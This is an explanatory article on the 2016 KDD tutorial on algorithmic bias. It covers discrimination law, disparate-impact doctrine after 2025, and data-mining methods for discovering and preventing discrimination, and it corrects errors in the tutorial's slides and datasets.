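# The KDD 2016 tutorial on algorithmic bias by Sara Hajian, Francesco Bonchi and Carlos Castillo

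## What the tutorial set out to do and the law it started from

A computer program that makes or informs decisions about people has algorithmic bias if it tends to put some groups at an unfair disadvantage. Researchers in data mining, the field that extracts patterns and predictive models from large databases, have worked on this problem since at least 2008. On 13 August 2016, Sara Hajian, Francesco Bonchi and Carlos Castillo taught a tutorial on that work in San Francisco at KDD, one of the field's main conferences. Hajian and Castillo came from Eurecat, a research centre in Barcelona, and Bonchi from the ISI Foundation in Turin.

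Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo described the tutorial in *Algorithmic Bias*, a two-page paper in the conference proceedings. They aimed the tutorial at researchers interested in the technical side of discrimination and privacy, and assumed only an ordinary computer science background. Part I covered examples, causes and the law, Part II methods for finding discrimination in data, Part III methods for building models that avoid it, and Part IV open problems. Part of the motivation was political. In 2014 President Obama had called for a review of big data practices, and the resulting report warned that decisions informed by such data could have discriminatory effects even when nobody intended them.

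Near the beginning of their slides for *Algorithmic Bias* (2016), Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo warned against a line of reasoning they called dangerous. It holds that people can discriminate because their decisions contain subjective elements, but that algorithms cannot because they work only from objective inputs. Those inputs are often records of people's earlier decisions, and a model trained to imitate the decisions also learns the prejudice in them. Removing race from the data may not prevent this. Suppose loan officers used to refuse Black applicants more often, and a bank deletes the race column before training a model on the old files. If Black applicants live mostly in certain neighbourhoods, the neighbourhood column still predicts refusal, and the model will use it because it makes the predictions more accurate. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues observed in *Certifying and Removing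 Disparate Impact* (2015) that better learning methods make this problem worse, because they find subtler dependencies among the remaining columns.

Hajian and colleagues cited two studies of online advertising as evidence that algorithms discriminate. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) built AdFisher, a tool that creates artificial user profiles and records the ads each one receives. Profiles with the gender set to female received fewer ads for high-paying jobs. Latanya Sweeney (2013) found that searches for names used predominantly by Black people brought up ads about arrest records much more often than searches for names used predominantly by white people. Only Sweeney's study illustrates the point about deleted attributes, because a name is not a protected attribute but carries information about race, whereas the AdFisher profiles stated gender openly. Both studies measured an advertising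 system from the outside, so they show a difference in outcome but not its cause.

### Two tasks

The tutorial divided the technical response into two parts. The first, discrimination discovery, starts with a database of past decisions, a list of groups that might have suffered discrimination, and a legal criterion for unlawful discrimination. It returns the records, and the people, that meet the criterion. The natural user is an investigator, such as an equality authority with a bank's loan files. Hajian and colleagues explained that the search is hard because a bank may treat women and men alike overall but treat older women who want to buy a used car much worse, and the number of such contexts grows very fast with the number of columns. The database may also lack the column that matters because someone removed it to protect privacy.

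Discrimination prevention, which the tutorial also called fairness-aware data mining, starts with data that may be biased and produces a model whose decisions do not discriminate. Its natural user is the model's developer. The slides for Parts III and IV of *Algorithmic Bias* (2016) describe a common procedure in which the developer writes down a fairness constraint, changes the data, the learning algorithm or the finished model until the constraint holds, and then measures how much predictive quality was lost.

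Both tasks require a definition of discrimination that a program can check. The tutorial took its definitions from the law, so both tasks depend a good deal on how faithfully it translated them.

### The legal notions

Part I distinguished disparate treatment, where a person's treatment depends on membership of a protected group, from disparate impact, where the outcome depends on membership even though everyone apparently receives the same treatment. These American terms correspond only roughly to direct and indirect discrimination in European law. Disparate treatment depends on intent, whereas a European court can find direct discrimination without considering motive.

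Hajian and colleagues illustrated disparate treatment with a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling on insurance, case C-236/09. Under the ruling, insurers may not charge men and women differently, even if accurate, well-grounded and transparent statistics show that one sex costs more to insure. This is odd to a data miner, who would normally keep a column that improves prediction.

The American doctrine of disparate impact dates to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, both disproportionately disadvantaged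 Black applicants and employees, and the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because it concluded that Congress had meant the statute to address the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives.

A disparity alone has never been enough to win such a case. In 1989, in a dispute over an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court refused to infer disparate impact from the bare fact that the better jobs went mostly to white workers. The workers had to identify the particular practice that caused the gap. Congress rewrote part of that decision in 1991 but kept this requirement, and a claim under Title VII now runs in three steps:

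1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact, which the employer refuses to adopt.

The tutorial's measurements all belong to the first step and cover only part of it. A pattern in a table of decisions shows that outcomes differ, but not which of the employer's practices caused the difference.

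According to the slides, discrimination is hard to prove. Confessions are very rare, and so is evidence as blatant as that in a 1991 British case, in which an employer did not interview Chinese applicants for a job that required fluent Mandarin. Courts therefore sometimes divide the burden of proof between the two sides. The person complaining produces evidence of the consequences, and the defendant must then produce evidence that the process was fair. This arrangement gives discovery methods their most plausible legal use, because a defendant may have to explain a statistical finding even if it does not prove discrimination.

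Another approach is situation testing, in which investigators send out pairs of applicants who match in every respect except the protected attribute and compare how an employer or landlord treats them. Investigators can't run this experiment on a database of past decisions, so one of the methods in Part II instead searched the database for people who happened to be nearly alike.

The law also recognises genuine occupational requirements, which let an employer insist on the protected trait itself. The example on the slides was a male actor for a male role. Later in the deck, Hajian and colleagues classed another case as a genuine occupational requirement: a firm that rejects women more often because few of the women who apply can drive a truck. But driving a truck is a neutral requirement, which a lawyer would defend as a business necessity at the second step above. The difference matters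 because American law allows occupational requirements based on sex, religion or national origin only in narrow circumstances and never allows them for race, while an employer can defend a neutral requirement whichever group it affects.

### From doctrine to mined rules

To make the doctrines computable, the tutorial expressed them as classification rules, which are if-then patterns that a program extracts from data. Each rule has a confidence, the share of cases matching the "if" part that also match the "then" part. A rule counted as direct discrimination if its conditions named a protected group. The slides gave the example of a rule that refuses credit if the applicant is female and has no known savings. A rule counted as indirect discrimination if it affected the group through other attributes. An example is a rule that refuses credit if the applicant lives in New York in postal district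 10451.

The second rule does not mention race. To connect it to race, the analyst adds outside knowledge, such as census figures showing that most people in that district are Black. If most residents are refused and most are Black, the analyst infers that most Black residents are refused. The strength of this inference depends on the numbers. If 90% of the applicants from a district are refused and 90% of them are Black, at least 80% must be both, so the refusal rate among the Black applicants is at least 80/90, or 89%. If both figures are 60%, the same reasoning guarantees a rate of only 33%. Even a high rate does not show that Black applicants are at a disadvantage, because white applicants from the same district may fare just as badly. The disadvantage appears only when the analyst compares the district with the rest of the city.

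The tutorial's definitions confuse direct discrimination with indirect discrimination. Hajian and colleagues described direct discrimination as rules or procedures that impose "disproportionate burdens" on minorities, and described indirect discrimination in the same words, adding only that the rules do not mention the protected attribute. In law, disproportionate burden is the mark of indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination concerns how a decision-maker treated a person, so a woman treated worse because of her sex has a claim regardless of what happened to other women. The confusion was probably not accidental, since another slide states that discrimination law is concerned with a consequence "independently of the mechanism", which describes disparate impact fairly well but disparate treatment poorly.

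Both direct and indirect discrimination burden a group, so the two are distinguished by whether a protected attribute appears in the rule. This test can go wrong in both directions. Data mining can extract the rule "female, no savings, refuse" from the files of a bank that never looked at anyone's sex, if the women in the files had lower incomes and the bank looked at income. The rule includes sex because the analyst's table has a column for it. Conversely, a lender who singles out a postal district to avoid Black customers is discriminating deliberately, although the resulting rule mentions only an address. American law treats neutral-looking measures as intentional discrimination when their purpose is racial, as the Office of Legal Counsel insists. Whether a decision made through a proxy is direct discrimination therefore depends on why someone chose the proxy, or on how closely it tracks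 the group. The wording of a mined rule doesn't show either, so the labels are best read as descriptions of a pattern's form.

### Group measures and the four-fifths rule

After finding a pattern, the analyst needs to measure the disparity. The tutorial's basic measures all compare p₁, the share of the protected group that was refused a benefit, with p₂, the share of everyone else that was refused it. If 100 women and 100 men apply for a job and the employer selects 30 of the women and 50 of the men, p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.50. The table gives the four measures for this case and two others, one in which hardly anyone is selected and one in which almost everyone is.

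| Measure | Formula | Legal system named on the slides | Men 50%, women 30% selected | Men 10%, women 6% selected | Men 98%, women 90% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | UK law | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₂ | EU Court of Justice | 1.40 | 1.04 | 5.00 |
| Relative chance | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) | US courts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Odds ratio | risk ratio / relative chance | none | 2.33 | 1.74 | 5.44 |

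The choice of measure can decide the outcome of a case. When jobs are scarce, nearly everyone is refused, so the risk ratio stays close to 1 even when selection is very uneven, but the relative chance shows the imbalance. When refusals are rare, the risk ratio shows it more clearly. In the last column, women are refused five times as often as men, but their chance of selection is 92% of the men's. The tutorial also listed versions that compare the protected group with the whole population instead of with everyone else. One of these, the extended lift, became the main tool of its rule-mining method.

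In the United States, the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, sets a threshold for the relative chance. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb, and Feldman and colleagues noted that the Supreme Court has resisted any "rigid mathematical formula" for disparate impact.

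Hajian and colleagues misstated the rule on one slide in Part II. They divided the probability of refusal in the protected group by the probability of refusal in the other group, and wrote that according to the EEOC a result of 0.8 or less means disparate impact. They cited Feldman and colleagues, whose definition uses the probability of a favourable outcome. In the first case in the table, the selection rates give 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which is well below the threshold, but the slide's formula gives 0.70/0.50 = 1.4, so anyone who applied it literally would clear an employer who disadvantages women. If the employer instead selected 50% of the women and 30% of the men, the formula would give 0.50/0.70 = 0.71, which would wrongly indicate disparate impact against women.

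Inverting the threshold to flag refusal ratios above 1.25 does not fix the formula, because it would flag the first case but miss the second, where women have 60% of the men's chance of selection but a refusal ratio of only 1.04.

The error looks isolated. An earlier slide in the same deck correctly describes American courts as looking at selection rates, and the slides for Part III of *Algorithmic Bias* correctly state the rule that if 50% of male applicants get the job, at least 40% of female applicants should. The error matters mainly to readers who copy the formula into code.

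### American law since 2025

The federal government has since turned against the American doctrine behind these measures. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the doctrine in their own civil rights work, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

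On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law, went further and told the EEOC that its 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that nearly every hiring method has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who are liable for disparities will be tempted to watch the racial balance of their results and adjust them by race, which is itself discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven lost in the Supreme Court after discarding a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The office concludes that disparate impact is lawful only as a way of uncovering practices that were probably intentional discrimination.

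On that reading the three-step test survives, but each step favours the employer. A practice need only be a rational or helpful way of serving a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. These closely resemble the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company, but it fits poorly with the Court's judgment, which accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and held that good intentions were no excuse.

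The opinion binds no court. Crowell & Moring advised clients that employers can still face disparate-impact liability under Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and state-law claims remain. *Griggs* and the 1991 statute still stand, and the Supreme Court expressly left the constitutional question open in *Ricci*. Who enforces the doctrine has changed, and employers can now expect defendants to borrow the Justice Department's arguments.

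The four-fifths rule is more vulnerable than the doctrine because it exists only in the guidelines. In July 2026 the EEOC sent the White House budget office a final rule rescinding them for review, as Constangy's *The Big Ten* reported, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the agency as close to withdrawing them. The guidelines remain in force until a rescission takes effect. After that, an analyst could still compute a ratio of selection rates and a plaintiff could still offer it as evidence, but the EEOC would no longer endorse the 0.8 threshold.

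The Justice Department's reasoning has more serious consequences for the tutorial's other task, prevention. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even race-neutral measures as intentional discrimination if they are taken to change the racial balance, and a developer who alters a hiring model so that it selects racial groups at more equal rates is acting for that purpose. In 2016, such an alteration looked like a way to comply with the law. The European Union's equality directives still treat direct and indirect discrimination as separate legal categories.

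## How the surveyed methods find discrimination in past decisions

Part II of the tutorial presented six methods for searching a database of past decisions for discrimination. They differ mainly in whom they compare. Rule mining compares a protected group with everyone in the same circumstances, and nearest-neighbour testing compares one person with similar people. The later methods look for causes or work around missing data. One of the six, a predictability test by Feldman and colleagues, belongs with the data-repair technique they built on it.

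### Mining rules

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, introduced the rule-mining method. The analyst lists the groups that might suffer discrimination, and a program extracts every rule of the form A, B → C that covers enough records. A is a protected group, B is a context such as living in New York, and C is an outcome such as refusal of credit. The program then drops A from the rule and checks how much the confidence changes. The ratio is the extended lift:

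elift = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

In the slides' example, a bank refuses 25% of its applicants in New York but 75% of its Black applicants there, so the elift is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The analyst chooses a threshold α for deciding whether a rule is discriminatory. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (2010), a fuller account of the method, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini call a rule α-protective if its elift is below α and α-discriminatory otherwise. The slides also count a rule as protective if its elift equals α, but two slides later they classify the New York rule as discriminatory at α = 3, which fits only the 2010 definition.

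A fixed α makes discrimination against larger groups harder to detect. Ruggieri and colleagues proved that the elift also equals the group's share of refusals in a context divided by its share of applicants in that context. A share of refusals can't exceed 1, so a group that makes up half the applicants cannot have an elift above 2. At α = 3, the method could not flag a bank that refused every woman and accepted every man if equal numbers of each applied.

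The result also depends on whether the rule describes acceptance or refusal, as with the simpler group measures. In one example from Ruggieri and colleagues, 84.6% of a group got a good credit rating, against 96.3% of everyone in the context. The elift for good ratings is 0.88, which looks harmless, but the elift for bad ratings (15.4% against 3.7%) is about 4.2. Ruggieri and colleagues therefore defined strong α-protection, which requires both elifts to stay below α.

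The analyst can also use census figures, as in the earlier example of postal district 10451, to put a lower limit on the elift when the bank's files don't record race. This exposes possible redlining, the refusal of credit to a whole neighbourhood. If the bank refuses 95% of the district's applicants and 80% of the people there are Black, it must have refused at least (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)/0.80 = 93.75% of the district's Black applicants. The city's refusal rate is 25%, so the elift is at least 3.75. The calculation assumes that applicants resemble residents, which the analyst cannot confirm from census figures.

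Ruggieri and colleagues tested how much this kind of inference loses by removing the protected attributes from a credit dataset and trying to recover a rule about them from background facts. They could show that the rule's elift was at least 3.19, and its true value was 3.37. But the background facts came from the same dataset and were far more detailed than any census. When they allowed only facts with up to three conditions, the highest elift they could guarantee for any rule was 2.45.

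A high elift may have a lawful explanation, and the tutorial included a test for one. In its invented example, an employer in New York rejects 58% of the women who apply. It rejects 81% of the applicants who cannot drive a truck, and 91% of the women cannot. If driving is a legitimate requirement, it explains the women's rejections to degree p when two conditions hold:

- at least a share p of the women cannot drive, and
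- the rejection rate among people who cannot drive is at least p times the women's rejection rate.

Both conditions hold here for any p up to 0.91, so the test attributes the women's rejections almost entirely to driving.

The test leaves out the women who can drive. Suppose 100 women apply, and the employer rejects all nine who can drive and 49 of the 91 who cannot. The slide's three figures still hold as long as the employer also rejected enough men who cannot drive. Someone relying on the test would then accept a lawful explanation for the rejections and miss the nine women with the strongest complaint.

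### Situation testing with nearest neighbours

Hajian and colleagues acknowledged that rule mining compares groups whose members may differ in skills or other traits that can lawfully affect a decision. It also produces many overlapping rules but no clear list of the people affected. In *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) dealt with both problems by adapting situation testing, an experiment with matched pairs of applicants, to existing records.

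For each woman whom a bank refused a loan, one surveyed method finds the k women and k men most similar to her, using only attributes that a lender may lawfully consider. It then compares the refusal rates of the two groups. In the slides' example, the rates are 0.75 for the women and 0.25 for the men. The difference of 0.50 exceeds the chosen threshold of 0.3, so the method labels her case as discriminatory. It then trains a second model on these labels to describe the circumstances in which such cases occur.

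Developers can also use the labels to prevent discrimination. Before training a new model, they change the labelled refusals to approvals so that the model learns from corrected decisions. According to the slides, this substantially reduced discrimination on a census dataset, measured with a threshold of 0.10, with little loss of accuracy.

The result depends on what counts as similar. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) lists the need for a distance function as a drawback of individual measures like this one. It also describes a later algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns from data how much weight to give each attribute.

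A deeper objection is that matching a woman with men who have the same salary and savings assumes that her sex could change while her finances stayed the same. If women earn less because of their sex, the men who match her are unusually poor for men, and the comparison hides part of her disadvantage. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann has criticised discrimination testing in general on these grounds.

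Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, accepted the objection and changed the comparison. Their method needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how sex affects salary, how salary affects savings and so on. They use it to calculate what a woman's record would have been if she were a man. In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048 would have had a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852 as a man. The program still compares her with similar women, but it now looks for men whose records resemble the calculated one. It also calculates a confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates, which matters when k is small. By their formula, the slides' difference of 0.50 would narrowly miss significance at the 5% level with four neighbours in each group but would easily reach it with fifteen.

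They first tried the method on 5,000 invented loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Their equations lowered the women's salaries by $15,000 on average and also lowered their balances. The bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. With k = 15, ordinary situation testing found 55 cases of discrimination, and the counterfactual version found the same 55 and 233 more.

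Neither number measures accuracy. The bank applied one formula to everyone and never looked at sex, so ordinary situation testing should have found nothing if the matches were perfect. The averages that Alvarez and Ruggieri report suggest that the 55 cases came from small mismatches near the cutoff, which can look like discrimination. The similar women had an average score of about $224,800, just below the cutoff, and the similar men about $227,900, just above it. The other 233 cases appear because the new comparison treats the bank's formula as responsible for the pay gap that the equations put into the data.

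The second experiment used records of 21,790 real law school applicants, but with an invented admissions rule based on grades and test scores. Again with k = 15, the results were:

| Protected group | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white applicants | 33 cases | 256 cases |
| Women | 77 cases | 78 cases |
| Non-white women, as a single group | 14 cases | 130 cases |

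For women, the ordinary method found more statistically significant cases than the counterfactual version, 57 against 43. The advantage of the counterfactual version therefore depends on how strongly the assumed causal model links the protected attribute to grades and scores. Alvarez and Ruggieri also looked for discrimination against non-white women. They found 8 cases when they required discrimination by race and by sex in separate tests, and 130 when they treated non-white women as a single group.

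Ordinary situation testing checks whether the bank treated a woman worse than a man with the same finances, which is close to direct discrimination. The counterfactual version checks whether she would have got the loan if she had been a man all along, and Alvarez and Ruggieri present it as a test for indirect discrimination under European law. They concede that using it on data already known to be biased sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that a bank might still justify considering income. They also concede that nobody can claim a causal model of this kind is the truth, and propose that the parties agree on one. That would be hard in a lawsuit, because whoever chooses the equations largely decides how many cases the method will find.

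### The causal network

Bonchi and Hajian had already worked on causation before the tutorial. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, argued that proof of discrimination in law requires evidence of causation, while existing data mining methods measured only correlation. They started from the philosopher Patrick Suppes's theory, in which a possible cause must satisfy two conditions: it comes before its effect, and it raises the probability of the effect. They turned this into a network as follows:

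1. Each value of each attribute, such as "sex = female", becomes a node. The analyst supplies the order in time, because the table has no dates. For census data, age, race and sex come first, then education and marital status, then occupation, and finally income.
2. The program draws an arrow from u to v if u comes no later than v and P(v | u) > P(v | not u).
3. It removes arrows that add little, by maximising the fit to the data minus a penalty for complexity, (log s)/2 for each parameter, where s is the number of records.
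4. Each remaining arrow gets the weight P(v | u) − P(v | not u). The slides print this formula with u and v exchanged.

To score a group, the program runs many random walks from the group's node, following heavier arrows more often. The score is the share of walks that reach the bad outcome before the good one. If the analyst regards a node as a lawful reason for the disparity, the share of these walks that pass through it measures how much it explains.

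The best demonstration uses graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university rejected 70% of the women and 56% of the men, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The network contained no arrow from "female" to rejection, and every path between them passed through a department. This structure correctly indicated that the gap came from the choice of department, whereas comparing rejection rates alone would have suggested discrimination by the university.

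Suppes' two conditions alone would not have achieved this. Being female comes before an admissions decision, and at Berkeley it raised the probability of rejection, so it met both conditions. Bonchi and colleagues call the conditions "necessary but not sufficient" and rely on the third step to remove false causes. That step can use only the attributes in the table. Suppose a bank refuses people with low incomes, and the women in its files have low incomes because of how the data were collected. If the files record income, the program can drop the direct arrow from sex to refusal; otherwise, the arrow stays and looks like discrimination.

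The conditions aren't always necessary either. Suppose the women who apply have better credit histories than the men, but the bank holds the women to a higher standard and so refuses both groups at the same rate. Being female then doesn't raise the probability of refusal, so the program discards the arrow in the second step and doesn't restore it later.

The scores are a poor guide to how often people suffered the bad outcome, though Bonchi and colleagues praised them as very clear signals, with values near 0 or 1. In the census data, 88% of Black people had low incomes, against 75% of everyone else, and the score for being Black was 0.994. In a German credit dataset, people who had lived at their address for a short time, a slightly longer time and a long time all scored exactly 1, although 70% of the people in the dataset had a good credit rating. A score of 1 only means that every walk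 through a sparse network ended at the same node.

### Bayesian networks and privacy attacks

Mancuhan and Clifton (2014) used ordinary Bayesian networks, which model dependence between attributes but not causation. Their method builds one network from all the data and a second without the protected attributes and anything directly connected to them. If the two networks lead to different decisions about a person, and the ratio of the predicted probabilities of refusal is at least α, the method reports discrimination. This catches redlining without outside knowledge. But the second network also loses legitimate attributes, such as income, if they are directly connected to sex or race, so lawful reliance on income can look like discrimination.

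The last approach deals with files that lack the protected attribute or that someone altered before release. Ruggieri, Hajian, Kamiran and Zhang (2014) noticed that an investigator working with such files resembles an attacker trying to recover private information from anonymised data, and borrowed the attacker's techniques. One technique calculates limits on the overlap between two groups of known size, as in the redlining calculation. Another applies when a company has changed a few decisions to remove a disparity from its data. The investigator trains a model on the altered data, finds the people closest to its decision boundary, and changes their decisions back until the original disparity returns. This requires knowing the original disparity, which a company that hides its decisions is unlikely to reveal.

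### The German credit data

Several of the tutorial's examples from real data came from the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 records. The slides illustrated α-protection at α = 3 with two rules from this dataset. Among people with no known savings, 18% had bad credit, compared with 27% of those in the category "female, divorced, separated or married", an elift of 1.52. Among people who wanted to buy a used car, 17% had bad credit, compared with 100% of those over 52 in the same category. This elift of 6.06 exceeded α, so the method classified the second rule as discriminatory.

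The second rule is based on three people. If each had the average risk for used-car buyers, all three would have bad credit about once in 220 times. But when Ruggieri and colleagues accepted rules with as few as three supporting records, their program extracted 20 million rules that named a protected group. Many of these overlap, but a search that large will still find many groups of three who all have bad credit by chance.

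The category was also wrong. *South German Credit* (2019), the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected version of the data, explains that single men have the same code as women who are or were married, so nobody can recover a person's sex from the variable. The three people over 52 may all have been men. The same error affects the slides' nearest-neighbour results, which describe "discriminated women" who asked for small loans. It also affects the causal network's score of 0.294 for this category, which would make the supposed women one of the few favoured groups in the data.

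The slides describe the outcome as the bank's decision to grant or deny a loan, but according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. Everyone in the table had already received credit, so the rules describe who failed to repay and can't include the bank's refusals. If the bank had held women to a stricter standard, the women it accepted would probably have repaid more reliably than the men, and the method would have indicated that women were favoured. The records also date from 1973 to 1975, and bad loans were deliberately oversampled, so their share in the data is far higher than it was at the bank.

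These errors don't affect the methods, because the definition of elift, the bounds for redlining and the search for neighbours don't depend on what a code means. They also don't affect the New York and truck-driver examples, which were invented. But they do invalidate the evidence that the methods had found discrimination against women in real lending. The census data can't replace that evidence, because its outcome is a person's income, which no single institution decided. The Berkeley records do contain decisions. Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), a study listed on the slides, also examined decisions, using rule mining and nearest neighbours to look for gender bias in an Italian fund for young scientists.

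## How the surveyed methods keep models from discriminating

Part III of the tutorial sorted methods for preventing discrimination according to where they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the learning algorithm, and post-processing changes the finished model or its output. All three follow the approach described earlier of imposing a fairness constraint and then measuring the lost accuracy.

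Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy had already sorted their own methods into these three categories in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, and Pessach and Shmueli still used them to organise their 2020 survey, *Algorithmic Fairness*.

### Changing the training data

In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) aimed for statistical parity, so they measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In their example, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women, a gap of 40 percentage points.

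Their first technique, massaging, changes past decisions. A program learns from the files how likely each applicant was to be accepted, then picks the rejected woman with the highest score (40%) and the accepted man with the lowest (69%). Swapping their outcomes narrows the gap by 1/5 + 1/5, or 40 percentage points, so one swap is enough to leave each group with three acceptances. Choosing people near the decision boundary should disturb the model least. But the scores, and therefore the judgement about which women nearly deserved the job, come from the same biased decisions. Massaging also turns some men's acceptances into refusals to keep the total number of acceptances constant, whereas the nearest-neighbour method described earlier changes only refusals that look discriminatory.

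Reweighing changes how much each record counts in training but leaves the decisions unchanged. Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of sex and outcome if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. Half the applicants are women and 60% of applicants were accepted, so accepted women should make up 30% of the records. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75 and the one rejected man 2, which brings the weighted acceptance rate to 60% for both sexes. If an algorithm can't use weights, the developer can duplicate and delete records in the same proportions. Preferential sampling duplicates and deletes the records nearest the decision boundary.

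Kamiran and Calders tested these techniques on census records, using them to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted a high income 16.48 percentage points more often for men than for women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.65 points. In Dutch census data, the same deletion cut the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points, so its effect depends heavily on the remaining columns.

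With preferential sampling, the gap in the first dataset fell to 3.32 points and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so the tree lost almost a fifth of its advantage over that guess. The remaining gap shows that a model trained on balanced data can still make unbalanced predictions. Massaging did about as well as preferential sampling, and reweighing did somewhat worse.

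Feldman and colleagues change the applicants' attributes other than sex and leave the outcomes as they are. They first test how well a program can predict an applicant's sex from those attributes. They measure this by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for women and for men, which is 50% for a blind guess.

If a model breaks the four-fifths rule, its decisions can be used to predict gender. Suppose a model selects 30% of women and 50% of men. Guessing that everyone selected is a man and everyone else is a woman will be wrong for 30% of the women and 50% of the men, a balanced error rate of 40%. More generally, if a model selects a share β of the women and breaks the rule, this guess has a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, which is 46.25% for β = 0.3. If even the best predictor of gender has a higher balanced error rate than that, no model that selects 30% of the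 women can break the rule.

The guarantee depends on having the best predictor, because a stronger one may find a pattern that a weaker one missed. When a model selects few women, the limit gets so close to 50% that the test can hardly separate safe data from unsafe data. A dataset can also fail the test even if the employer's own model ignores the columns that reveal sex.

If a dataset fails, the program repairs each column. It takes a person's percentile within their own group, finds the value at that percentile in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values. In an invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625.

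The repair preserves the ranking of scores within each sex but can reverse it between a woman and a man. A woman's score of 600 drops to 512.5, while a man's score of 475 rises to 587.5. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, so an employer who repaired a hiring test this way would probably break the law.

Feldman and colleagues measured utility as one minus the balanced error rate of the model's predictions. Full repair reduced utility from about 74% to 72% on the census data. On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. Developers can limit the loss by moving values only part of the way toward their fully repaired values. Because the repair treats each column separately, combinations of columns may still reveal the group, for instance if two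 test scores rise together among men but not among women.

Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer (2013) applied the recipe to mined rules. When a rule's extended lift reaches α, their program edits records until the lift falls below α, either by relabelling some successful men as women or by changing some men's approvals to refusals. Hajian (2013) reports in *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* that the second edit, which treats men worse, removed all 274 discriminatory rules from the census data at α = 1.2 without removing or creating any other rule.

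### How much of a gap to remove

All these methods treat the measured gap as something to eliminate. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, objected that part of it may have a legitimate explanation. They invented a university with two programmes:

| Programme | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 800 | 120 (15%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |
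| Computer science | 200 | 70 (35%) | 800 | 360 (45%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 (19%) | 1,000 | 410 (41%) |

The overall gap between men's and women's admission rates is 22 points. To find how much of it comes from the choice of programme, the method estimates each programme's admission rate without bias as the average of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. At those rates, the university would have admitted 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 40% = 36% of the men and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% of the women. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 points, and the other 10 are discrimination.

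Now suppose a developer removes all 22 points. Women apply mostly to medicine, the harder programme to enter, so their overall rate can match the men's only if they have an advantage within the programmes. Starting from the unbiased rates, the developer would have to raise women's rates by 6 points and lower men's by 6. Men would then have a lower chance of admission than women in both programmes, with medicine admitting 26% of women and 14% of men, and computer science 46% of women and 34% of men.

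Using the programmes' actual overall rates, 17% and 43%, instead of the averages would raise the explained part to 15.6 points. But medicine's rate is low partly because most applicants to medicine were women and the university discriminated against women. Treating 17% as medicine's normal rate would turn discrimination against women into discrimination against a programme that women prefer, which is a form of redlining.

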